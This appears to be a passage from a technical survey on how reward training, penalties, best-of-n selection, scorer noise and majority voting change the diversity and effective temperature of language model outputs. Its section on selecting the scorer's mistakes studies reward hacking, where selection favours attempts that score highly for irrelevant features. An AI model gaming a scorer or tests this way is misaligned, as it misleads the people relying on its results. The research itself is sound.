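| 1 | 0.2 | 55% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 98% | 88% |
| 0.02 | 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

With β at 0.05, the model picks the better option 98% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 2. The temperature would have to reach 20 to bring this down to 55%. A system can be almost deterministic at temperature 1 mainly because training has already divided the difference in reward by a small number, and the result is part of the logits before the sampling temperature is applied.

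The equation has the same form as the definition of effective temperature, with reward as the utility index. Matching the terms gives τ = βT, so at β = 0.05 and T = 1, a difference of 0.05 in reward moves the log-odds by one. The standing preference b is the reference model's log-odds divided by T. The break-even gap, b × τ, is therefore β times the reference log-odds, which doesn't depend on T. If the reference model preferred B by 20 to 1, A would need about 0.15 more reward to reach even odds. With A's reward advantage of 0.2, the trained model would choose A 73% of the time at T = 1 instead of 98%.

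At T = 1, the equation also applies to long answers if the reward depends only on the final decision. At other temperatures, it is only a guide for long answers, because dividing every token's logits by T is not the same as dividing the log-odds of the final decision by T.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum, that the model can represent it, and that there is a penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under these assumptions, the trained model never becomes fully deterministic as long as the reference model gives every option some probability. Two outputs with equal reward also keep the same relative odds as before, so ideal training would preserve the variety among equally good answers.

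Many developers now omit the penalty in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks with checkable answers. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) leaves it out because it often has a negligible or counterproductive effect on reasoning tasks. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes stopping the training early as an implicit penalty, but expresses doubt that the exact Bayesian result still holds in that case.

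Even a penalty that researchers consider strong is weak according to the formula. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tested β = 0.04, which it describes as substantially larger than its usual value. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, dividing the difference by 0.04 adds 25 to the log-odds of a correct answer. At the optimum, a model that was right once in a thousand attempts before training would be wrong about once in 70 million, though real runs end far short of that. In the experiment, the stronger penalty delayed the collapse of training but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts.

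A model that can't represent the optimum may settle on a narrower range of answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a small β makes this more likely. Suppose training can produce either of two models. The first gives varied answers, 97% of them valid, and its divergence from the reference model is 1. The second repeats a few safe answers, 99% of them valid, and its divergence is 5. The objective is 0.97 − β for the varied model and 0.99 − 5β for the repetitive one, so the repetitive model scores higher whenever β is below 0.005.

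With no penalty, variety can disappear even among answers that earn the same reward. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (D'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which each possible solution has its own logit. A small training step raises the logit of a correct solution c in proportion to π_c(1 − P), where π_c is the probability of that solution and P is the total probability of a correct answer. If one correct solution has a probability of 0.3 and another 0.1, the logit of the more common one rises three times as fast. The model then produces that solution more often, the next step widens the gap, and in the limit that solution takes all the probability.

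A solution that has become rare is also unlikely to recover, because the model learns only from the attempts it samples. If a solution has a probability of 0.001 and the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, the solution appears in fewer than 2% of the groups. In the effective-temperature equation, all of this narrowing is a change in b. The two solutions have the same reward, so the model's growing preference for one over the other can't be a response to value.

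### Undoing the training with one temperature

If training mostly multiplied a model's logits by a constant, a higher sampling temperature would reverse it. A quick experiment at Anthropic suggested that this was roughly true of one model. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied whether models are well calibrated, for example whether the answers they give a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Their largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before any reward training. A version trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

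The formula shows what kind of training would produce this result. Suppose the reward tended to favour answers that were already likely, so that each reward term, Δr/β, was 1.5 times the reference log-odds. The trained log-odds would then be 2.5 times the original ones. With only one alternative, an answer with a probability of 70% would rise to 89%, and one at 80% would rise to 97%. Sampling at T = 2.5 would restore the original probabilities. If the reward had pushed some answers up for unrelated reasons, no single temperature could have corrected all three evaluations.

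Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reward training might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not repair. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found signs of such damage. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, an algorithm that scores several attempts at each problem against one another. Before training, the model generally gave its correct responses higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. Raising the temperature makes a model less confident across the board, but it can't restore a lost distinction between right and wrong answers.

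### Counting the plausible next tokens

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured how much training narrows a model's choices in ordinary text. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy per token, which they interpret as the effective number of plausible next tokens. A model that always had four equally likely next tokens would have a branching factor of 4. They sampled 50 outputs per prompt from models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9, on tasks ranging from exam questions to story writing.

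The versions given supervised and reward training had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of an output, the branching factor could be ten times lower, at 1.2 instead of about 12. A branching factor of 1.2 is roughly as uncertain as a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5%. Training accounted for more of the differences in branching factor than the model's size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

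With so few alternatives left, loosening the sampling settings should do little harm. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics exam questions by raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and top-p from 0.9 to 1.

| Model | Accuracy, tighter settings | Accuracy, looser settings | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
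| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |

In each size class, the trained models lost less than the base model. The paper describes the loss for trained models as typically below 10%, but this fits badly with the 19.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lost slightly more than the much larger base model. More than half of the loss for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came from the final step of raising top-p from 0.9 to 1 at a temperature of 1, which readmits the many unlikely tokens that top-p had been discarding. Training therefore does not necessarily make these settings harmless for a small model.

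Models that reason at length had even lower branching factors. On exam questions, the DeepSeek distilled models had lower branching factors than the ordinary Llama Instruct models at every matched length, including the first few tokens, so longer outputs can't fully explain the difference. DeepSeek made these models by supervised training on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. The 8-billion-parameter model started from a base model, so it acquired its low branching factor without any reward training of its own. The 70-billion-parameter model started from an Instruct model that had already had preference training.

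The branching factor doesn't distinguish variation in wording from variation in decisions. At 1.2 per token, a passage of 100 tokens has the equivalent of about 80 million equally likely versions, which may all reach the same decision. Yang and colleagues call the measure a strong predictor of how much accuracy varies between samples. In their own results, though, the two distilled DeepSeek models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, had the same branching factor of 1.23 at a temperature of 0.6, but the standard deviation of single-answer accuracy was 27.1 for the smaller model and 14.3 for the larger.

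### Which stage does the narrowing

Supervised fine-tuning often reduces variety more than reward training does, although people often blame reward training. In the formula, π_ref includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning, because the reference model has usually already been through it. Yang and colleagues followed a publicly released training pipeline on a story-writing task. Supervised training cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and two preference-training methods each lowered it only slightly more, to 2.17.

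The training stage with the larger effect can differ even within one family of models. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, supervised training lowered the branching factor by 42.3%, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, lowered it by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, supervised training lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

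In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 checkpoints of the newer Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. They generated 16 outputs per prompt, always at a temperature of 0.6, and measured how far apart the final answers were in meaning. The Think models reason before they answer and were trained on reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct models answer directly and were trained on a broader mix of sources. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

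| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Left at the end | 38 | 34 |

The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, yet on average it barely changed diversity, though some individual effects were large. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. The supervised figures aren't independent, because the Instruct line starts from the Think model after its supervised stage and recovers part of the diversity that model had lost.

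Karouzos and colleagues also examined models that had gone straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. These kept 93% of the original diversity, but their reliability on GSM8K had hardly changed either. They answered correctly in 49% to 61% of single attempts, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. This makes the small loss of diversity less surprising, and it may not show that reinforcement learning preserves diversity when it does improve reliability.

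OpenAI made text-davinci-002 with supervised training on highly rated samples, but before this was known, many people blamed the model's repetitive answers on training on human feedback. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 post by researchers at the company Conjecture, compares it with text-davinci-003, which did have reward training, by asking each for random numbers. The supervised model's most common answer, 97, did not dominate in the other model. The researchers conceded that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published soon afterwards, did show reward training making a model overconfident. A commenter added that the entropy of the next token can miss the problem entirely, because a model may have many ways to continue at every step of a story and still end every story with a wedding party.

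### Entropy collapse

When developers train a model for longer on tasks with checkable answers, the entropy of its next-token probabilities often falls quickly towards zero. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed this in every run where they did nothing to prevent it. According to Leon Ericsson's 2025 summary of the paper, the runs covered eleven models from four families and used no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance.

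Cui and colleagues fitted the relation R = −a·e^H + b, where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants for the run. Under this relation, performance rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of b − a when entropy reaches zero.

They trace the fall to the tokens that the reward favours. Making a rare token more likely spreads the probabilities out, and making a common one more likely concentrates them. A model's better attempts consist mostly of tokens that already had a high probability, so training concentrates the probabilities overall. The change in entropy depends on the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested an approximation of this rule on 44 intervals between saved checkpoints from 11 training runs. The approximation predicted the direction of the change in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7%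 in the size.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a model that had spent too long in supervised training before reinforcement learning began. At a temperature of 1.0, its eight attempts at a problem came out nearly identical. Between steps 50 and 200, the chance that at least one of ten attempts was right dropped from 53% to 18%. When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the algorithm has nothing to compare, so the model stops learning.

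*STARE* (2026) reports that raising the temperature during training only delays the collapse. The temperature stays fixed, but each update can keep widening the gaps between logits until they are wide enough to cancel the extra randomness.

The trade of entropy for performance that Cui and colleagues found describes training without intervention, and it can be avoided. Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever their model's entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and hovered around that level, while accuracy on a hard mathematics competition kept rising. Accuracy ended higher than in the run without the bonus, where entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off.

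### Variety in current models

D'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark, ModeBench, from problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph or planning meals from a pantry. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is, so rewording a solution doesn't count as variety. For seven commercially hosted models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, they calculated an effective number of correct solutions. This is the number of equally likely solutions for which two correct answers would match as often as the model's did. It ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

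On the hardest graph problems tested, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, and 95% of the pairs of answers to the same problem gave the same colouring. If the answers had been spread evenly over the possible colourings, about 19% of pairs would have matched. Even with 512 attempts per problem, the model found an average of only 1.7 different colourings on the hardest graphs, and 1.3 different solutions to programming problems that had about 355.

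GPT-5.6 Sol accepts a temperature setting when reasoning is turned off, and d'Aliberti and colleagues varied it from 0 to 2 on 480 problems, with eight attempts per problem. The last column is calculated from their averages.

| T | Attempts correct | Problems solved at least once | Different solutions per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.1% | 65.6% | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 61.2% | 72.3% | 1.16 |
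| 1 | 59.1% | 75.2% | 1.28 |
| 1.5 | 57.7% | 79.8% | 1.41 |
| 2 | 55.9% | 79.4% | 1.44 |

Across the whole range of the setting, the model went from one solution per solved problem to fewer than one and a half, and its accuracy fell six points. Other models respond differently. When the researchers raised the temperature from 1 to 1.5, Grok 4.3 lost about two points of accuracy, but Kimi K3's accuracy fell from 97% to 21%, and most of its answers ran until they hit the token limit.

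Nobody outside the companies can test these commercial models at earlier stages of training, so it's unclear how much of the narrowing came from reward training. To measure this, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained open models. Variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons for Qwen2.5-3B, across five kinds of problem and three training algorithms. The number of programming problems it solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

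### Training that keeps more variety

Several changes to training reduce this loss of variety. D'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution the model finds and keep training on all of them equally, whether the model found a solution once or a hundred times. On a small Qwen model, this nearly doubled both the share of problems solved within eight attempts and the effective number of solutions, compared with a standard algorithm. A KL penalty also preserved variety, but usually with a greater loss of correct answers. It can only keep variety that the reference model already has, but it did better than the stored examples on two kinds of problem where the reference model was varied enough.

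Other methods change the updates themselves. Cui and colleagues apply a KL penalty only to the tokens that reduce entropy most. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in a training library's documentation, this kept entropy more than ten times higher than in the ordinary run once that run had levelled off. It also raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO's limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability could determine whether entropy collapsed. Raising this limit from 0.2 to 0.28 prevented the collapse and even increased entropy.

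Training before reinforcement learning also affects how random a model's choices are. In *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026), models that first learned from a teacher's feedback on their own outputs began reinforcement learning with five to eight times the entropy of models that had learned from fixed examples. On geometry problems, the fixed-example models did better with a single attempt. With 16 attempts, the teacher-feedback model did better, though its lead was clear over only one of the two models it was compared with.

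### What the lost variety was worth

Some of the variety that training removes consists of mistakes. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers alone. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss of diversity remained, so most of it came from correct answers becoming less varied. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, and the rest came from the model making fewer kinds of error.

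*BODHI* (2026) found both effects in models that solve mazes. In a corridor, where there is only one way forward, reinforcement learning reduced the model's entropy, as it should. But it also reduced exploration among equally valid routes. The study also found that, in four model families, the training narrowed the choice between continuations with different meanings as well as between different phrasings.

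Training sometimes changes mainly the phrasing. Yang and colleagues had a Llama base model write answers, with a small Instruct model supplying the next word whenever the base model's prediction was uncertain. The base model's branching factor dropped soon after these interventions, most of which came early in the answer. They suggest that training mainly teaches a model to begin with stock words such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the base model could already write. The experiment may exaggerate the effect because it overrides the base model exactly where its predictions are uncertain. In story writing, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's vocabulary was much more varied than the base model's, but its stories were more alike. An AI judge still preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

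A user who needs one good decision may not need variety. Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for this view in tasks such as translation, but argue that a full range of probabilities lets people measure a model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor.

Effective temperature also depends on whose preferences are used to measure it. Developers usually fit a reward model so that the difference in reward between two answers equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 60% of raters like a brisk tone and 40% a warm one, the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Suppose the reference model uses each tone equally often and sampling is at temperature 1. With β = 1, the optimal model would be brisk 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, it would be brisk 98% of the time. Its effective temperature is then 0.1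 on the reward model's index, but negative for a user among the 40%, because the model nearly always picks the tone that this user likes less.

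## Picking the best of several attempts

Developers can also make a system's choices less random without retraining the model or changing the sampling temperature. In best-of-n sampling, the model makes n separate attempts at a task, a scorer rates each one, and the system keeps the attempt with the highest score.

Suppose each attempt ends in one of two decisions, A or B, and the scorer always rates A higher. If a single attempt yields A with probability p, then all n attempts yield B with probability (1 − p)^n. The system outputs B only in that case, so

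P(A) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of A in one attempt | n = 4 | n = 10 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.999 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.97 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

If a system outputs A whenever at least one attempt produces it, a model evenly split between A and B gives A 999 times in 1,000 with ten attempts. Selection can also reverse the model's preference. If the model picks B 19 times out of 20, the system picks A 96% of the time with 64 attempts. As the number of attempts grows in the second case, the system's choices become more random and then less so. Their entropy is 0.20 nats with one attempt, 0.67 with ten and 0.16 with 64.

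Selection can only pick a decision that the model produces, and a rare decision may take many attempts to appear. When p is 0.001, a 95% chance of getting A at least once takes about 3,000 attempts. By narrowing the model's choices, training therefore limits what selection can achieve afterwards, and the best sampling temperature depends on the number of attempts.

### Rank and size

The formula for P(A) doesn't contain the size of A's advantage. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change which attempt wins. Neither does any other change that keeps the scores in the same order. If the scorer has no noise, the system will choose A equally often whether A leads by a millionth of a point or by a thousand points.

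In reward training with a penalty, the log-odds grow in proportion to the difference in reward, but with best-of-n they jump as soon as one option scores higher. For an evenly split model and ten attempts, the log-odds of A are −6.9 whenever B scores higher and +6.9 whenever A does. Measured in the scorer's units, the effective temperature is close to zero for tiny differences, but a larger advantage doesn't make the system more likely to choose the better option. It makes the wrong choice once in 1,024 runs on average, whether the mistake costs a cent or a million dollars.

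Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution for any number of options. Let F(y) be the probability that a single attempt scores no higher than option y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two options have the same score, the system outputs y with probability

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

For example, suppose a model picks the worst of three options 30% of the time, the middle one 60% and the best one 10%. If the system keeps the best of four attempts, the figures become 1%, 65% and 34%. The middle option's share rises at first because it beats the worst one, then falls as the best option turns up more often. With 16 attempts, the system picks the best option 81% of the time.

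### Retrying until a test passes

A coding agent often doesn't need to rank its attempts. It can write a fix, run the tests and start again if they fail. If each attempt passes with probability 0.3, the chance of a pass within ten attempts is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 0.97. With no limit on attempts, the agent needs 1/0.3, or about 3.3, on average.

This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But a 30% success rate averaged over many tasks could also mean that the agent always succeeds on three tasks in ten and never on the others, in which case retrying would not help.

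Beirami and colleagues analyse this method under the name "rewind-and-repeat". The accepted attempt follows the model's own distribution, restricted to attempts that pass. Two fixes that both pass keep the relative odds they had in a single attempt, even if one is much better than the other. Retrying therefore selects very strongly for fixes that pass, but not for any other quality. Compared with best-of-n, retrying gives a lower win rate for the same departure from the model, but it raises the reward more for the same amount of computation.

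The tests can also be wrong. Suppose 30% of fixes are correct and all of them pass, but 5% of the incorrect fixes pass too. A single attempt then passes with probability 0.335, and 90% of the fixes that pass are correct. More attempts make it more likely that at least one passes, but they don't increase the share of passing fixes that are correct. Passing the tests raises the log-odds that a fix is correct by the logarithm of the ratio between the two pass rates, which here is ln 20, or about 3.0.

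### Noise in the scorer acts as a temperature

Many scorers are inconsistent. A model acting as judge might give the same attempt 7.2 on one occasion and 7.4 on another. Let each score be the attempt's reward r plus a fresh random error, and suppose the errors have a Gumbel distribution with scale s, like the shocks in McFadden's random utility model. Attempt i then gets the highest score with probability

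exp(r_i / s) / Σ_j exp(r_j / s)

This is the softmax formula again, applied to whole attempts instead of tokens, with s as the temperature. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses this equivalence to explain soft best-of-n, which deliberately draws the winning attempt from these probabilities instead of always taking the top one.

With many attempts, about np of them yield A and n(1 − p) yield B. Adding up the softmax weights on each side gives a ratio in which n cancels, so the log-odds approach

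log[P(A) / P(B)] = log[p / (1 − p)] + Δr / s

where Δr is A's advantage in reward. Suppose this advantage is 0.01 and s is 0.1. The second term is then only 0.1, and the advantage almost vanishes. An evenly split model becomes a system that picks A 52.5% of the time. A model that picks A 5% of the time becomes a system that picks it 5.5% of the time, and a million attempts would not raise that figure. With a noiseless scorer, 64 attempts were enough to reach 96%.

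If the model's own log-odds don't depend on the reward, the effective temperature on the scorer's index is s. The sampling temperature affects only the first term, the standing preference. If the model already responds to reward with an effective temperature of τ_m, the two responses add up:

1/τ = 1/τ_m + 1/s

A model with τ_m = 0.05 and a selector with s = 0.1 together have an effective temperature of about 0.033, which is lower than either.

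The noise has to be independent for each attempt. If a scorer underrates A by 0.02 every time, A's 0.01 advantage over B becomes a 0.01 disadvantage, and noiseless selection will reliably choose B.

The same letters have opposite meanings in different papers, so readers should check how each paper defines its symbols. Aminian and colleagues call β a temperature, although raising it makes selection sharper.

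| Where the symbol appears | Symbol | Sharper choices when it is | Relation to s or τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) | λ | small | s |
| Aminian and colleagues | β | large | 1/s |
| Penalised reward training | β | small | τ at T = 1 |
| Quantal response in games | λ | large | 1/τ |

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence between soft selection's limiting distribution and the one that n attempts produce is at most sinh²(1/(2s))/n. Reducing this bound to 0.01 takes 28 attempts at s = 1, but about 550,000 at s = 0.1. When s is small, the limiting distribution puts most of its weight on the attempts with the highest rewards, which the model may produce very rarely.

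### Other kinds of noise

Real errors needn't follow a Gumbel distribution, and the shape of their distribution determines whether more attempts help. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a very high score can come from a good attempt or a large error. Such a score is strong evidence of quality if large errors are extremely rare, but weak evidence if they are fairly common.

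If the upper tail of the errors falls off exponentially, as in a Gumbel distribution, each additional unit of score is equally strong evidence, and the log-odds level off as above. Large errors become rare faster under a normal distribution, so the log-odds keep rising, but only in proportion to the square root of log n. If A has an advantage of 0.01, the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model is evenly split, I calculate that the system would pick A about 56% of the time with 64 attempts and 62% with a million.

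Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, have the opposite effect. As n grows, the winning attempt is increasingly likely to have won because of a huge error. Selection helps at first, but the benefit then fades and the system's choices return to the model's original odds.

So reducing the noise usually helps more than adding attempts. If the errors are normal and independent, averaging 100 scores for each attempt would reduce their standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01. With 64 attempts, the system would then pick A about 93% of the time instead of 56%.

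### How far selection moves a model

Researchers often describe best-of-n by its win rate, the probability that the selected attempt scores higher than one fresh attempt. If scores never tie, the win rate is n/(n + 1), because all n + 1 attempts are equally likely to be the best and the selection was made from n of them. Ten attempts give a win rate of 91%, and 64 give 98.5%. Ties reduce the win rate. If a model can only answer A or B, gives each half the time, and each tie counts as half a win, the rate never exceeds 75%.

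A second measure is the KL divergence from the model's original distribution. Many papers used this formula for it:

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from placing every possible output on a scale from 0 to 1 according to the share of attempts that score below it. A single attempt is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, and the best of n attempts has density n·u^(n−1) at position u. The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

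The derivation treats every output as a separate point on the scale. When some outputs are likely enough to recur, each one covers a stretch of the scale, and merging points this way can only reduce the divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, not the exact value as earlier papers had claimed. If a model is evenly split between two possible outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 3.2 for 64 attempts and keeps growing as attempts are added. The formula is accurate for long texts that hardly ever repeat, but it can greatly exaggerate how far selection has shifted a decision between a few options.

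Best-of-n also comes very close to the best possible trade-off between win rate and divergence. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived the distribution with the highest win rate for any given divergence. This distribution is the optimal policy from penalised reward training, with each output's reward replaced by its rank. The win rate of best-of-n is always within one percentage point of this optimum, and the gap is largest at n = 2.

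That result assumes continuous scores and counts wins regardless of their size. When the goal is average reward and there are few options, best-of-n can do noticeably worse. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three outputs, which the model produces 75%, 20% and 5% of the time. Ordinary best-of-n stayed well short of the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence until n reached about 50. Soft selection came close at every n because the developer could adjust its temperature as well as the number of attempts.

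A win rate can't replace a measurement of effective temperature, because similar win rates don't mean similar choices. In another example with three options, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n and the penalised optimum had nearly the same trade-off between win rate and divergence, but could assign quite different probabilities to the options.

### Selecting the scorer's mistakes

With 64 attempts, there is a 47% chance that the highest-scoring one comes from the top 1% of the model's output, as ranked by the scorer. A scorer can judge ordinary attempts well and still be wrong about that top 1%, which may include attempts that scored highly because of formatting or some other irrelevant feature. Picking the highest score selects these attempts as efficiently as it selects good ones. When this makes the real results worse, researchers call it over-optimisation or reward hacking.

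Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. Its verdicts on pairs of answers served as training data for smaller reward models, which then did the selecting. As n grew, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the divergence from the original model, it followed

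R = d(α − γd)

where α and γ are constants for each scorer (γ is another β in the original). They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

According to this formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2γ) and disappears at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Because divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the gain can decline very slowly as n increases. If the gain peaked at 32 attempts, it would disappear at about 59,000.

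Ordinary noise can't explain the decline. If quality and error are both normally distributed, an attempt's expected quality rises by a fixed fraction of any increase in its score, equal to quality's share of the total variance. With equal variances, expected quality rises by half as much as the score, so it never declines as the score increases. Gao and colleagues concluded that the scorers' errors must have some other structure.

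A scorer may be least reliable on bad attempts. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that if the scorer's errors are normally distributed and largest where quality is lowest, best-of-n becomes worse than choosing at random once there are enough attempts. The scores of the worst attempts vary the most, so the highest scores eventually go to them. In one simulation where selection failed this way, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs of attempts correctly.

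Some recent failures have been severe. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, answer questions from three reasoning tests and used a reward model called OASST to choose among up to 512 attempts. They also tried a selector that ignores the reward model's score and prefers typical attempts. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that an attempt was atypical.

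| Test | Reward model, best accuracy at any n | Reward model, n = 512 | Typicality alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model ended up choosing a wrong answer more than 98% of the time. On all three tests, choosing the most typical of 512 attempts did better than using the reward model at its best n.

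Other evidence suggests that such failures are uncommon with better scorers. Gui, Shao and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with up to 32 attempts per question. The top-scoring eighth of attempts was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. With one model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two attempts and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. Three others lowered accuracy as soon as they were used for selection, and the loss at 32 attempts was between 7.6 and 17.1 points. Measured by correctness, selection with these three pushed the system's choices in the wrong direction, even though it followed the scorer's ranking exactly.

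They also tested four reward models on mathematics problems with up to 256 attempts. None showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy when given both the question and the answer. When one model, Tulu, was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at four attempts and was 6.0 points lower at 256. This decline mostly disappeared when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual chat format, so the missing question was probably not the whole cause.

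The two studies used different scorers and numbers of attempts, so they don't contradict each other. Yu and colleagues also chose a setting where the problem was easy to see. Together, the studies show that the number of attempts a system can safely use depends on the scorer and the task.

### Matching the number of attempts to the scorer

Better training data lets a scorer withstand more selection, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

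√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the permitted divergence from the original model. They derived this from a simplified model in which quality is normally distributed. They then tested it with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

Best-of-n has a divergence of about log n, so extra attempts stop helping once log n is comparable to log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the data. Increasing M from a thousand to a million doubles log M but raises the maximum gain from selection by only about 41%.

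A developer can also soften the selection, so that the highest-scoring attempt isn't always chosen. Aminian and colleagues tested this by having a small Olmo model respond to adversarial prompts and using a separate AI judge to measure true quality. With a weak scorer, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. In their theory, a lower selection temperature makes the choice follow the scores more closely, which helps only to the extent that the scores are accurate. With a perfect scorer, ordinary best-of-n has the better guarantee.

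The simplest remedy is to limit n. Gui, Shao and colleagues used half of their questions to check whether the highest-scoring attempts were better than average and, if not, to choose a smaller n. In the six problem cases, this made accuracy on the other half 9.2 percentage points higher than always using 32 attempts. Soft selection did about equally well. The check requires questions with known answers, and it can't rule out a failure when n is larger than the number of attempts tested. A scorer that makes a disastrous error on one attempt in 10,000 will usually look safe in a test with 32.

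## Majority voting over several attempts

A system can also choose among its attempts without a scorer, by sampling several answers to the same question and returning the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named this method self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had the model write out its reasoning before each answer, then counted only the answers. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains of reasoning that lead to it, and the vote estimates which answer is most probable.

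Taking a majority vote over 40 chains of reasoning per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to its text reduced accuracy to 59.9%, but adjusting that probability for the length of the text raised it to 74.1%. The method only works if software can check whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters but hard for essays. It also relies on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct chains of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do.

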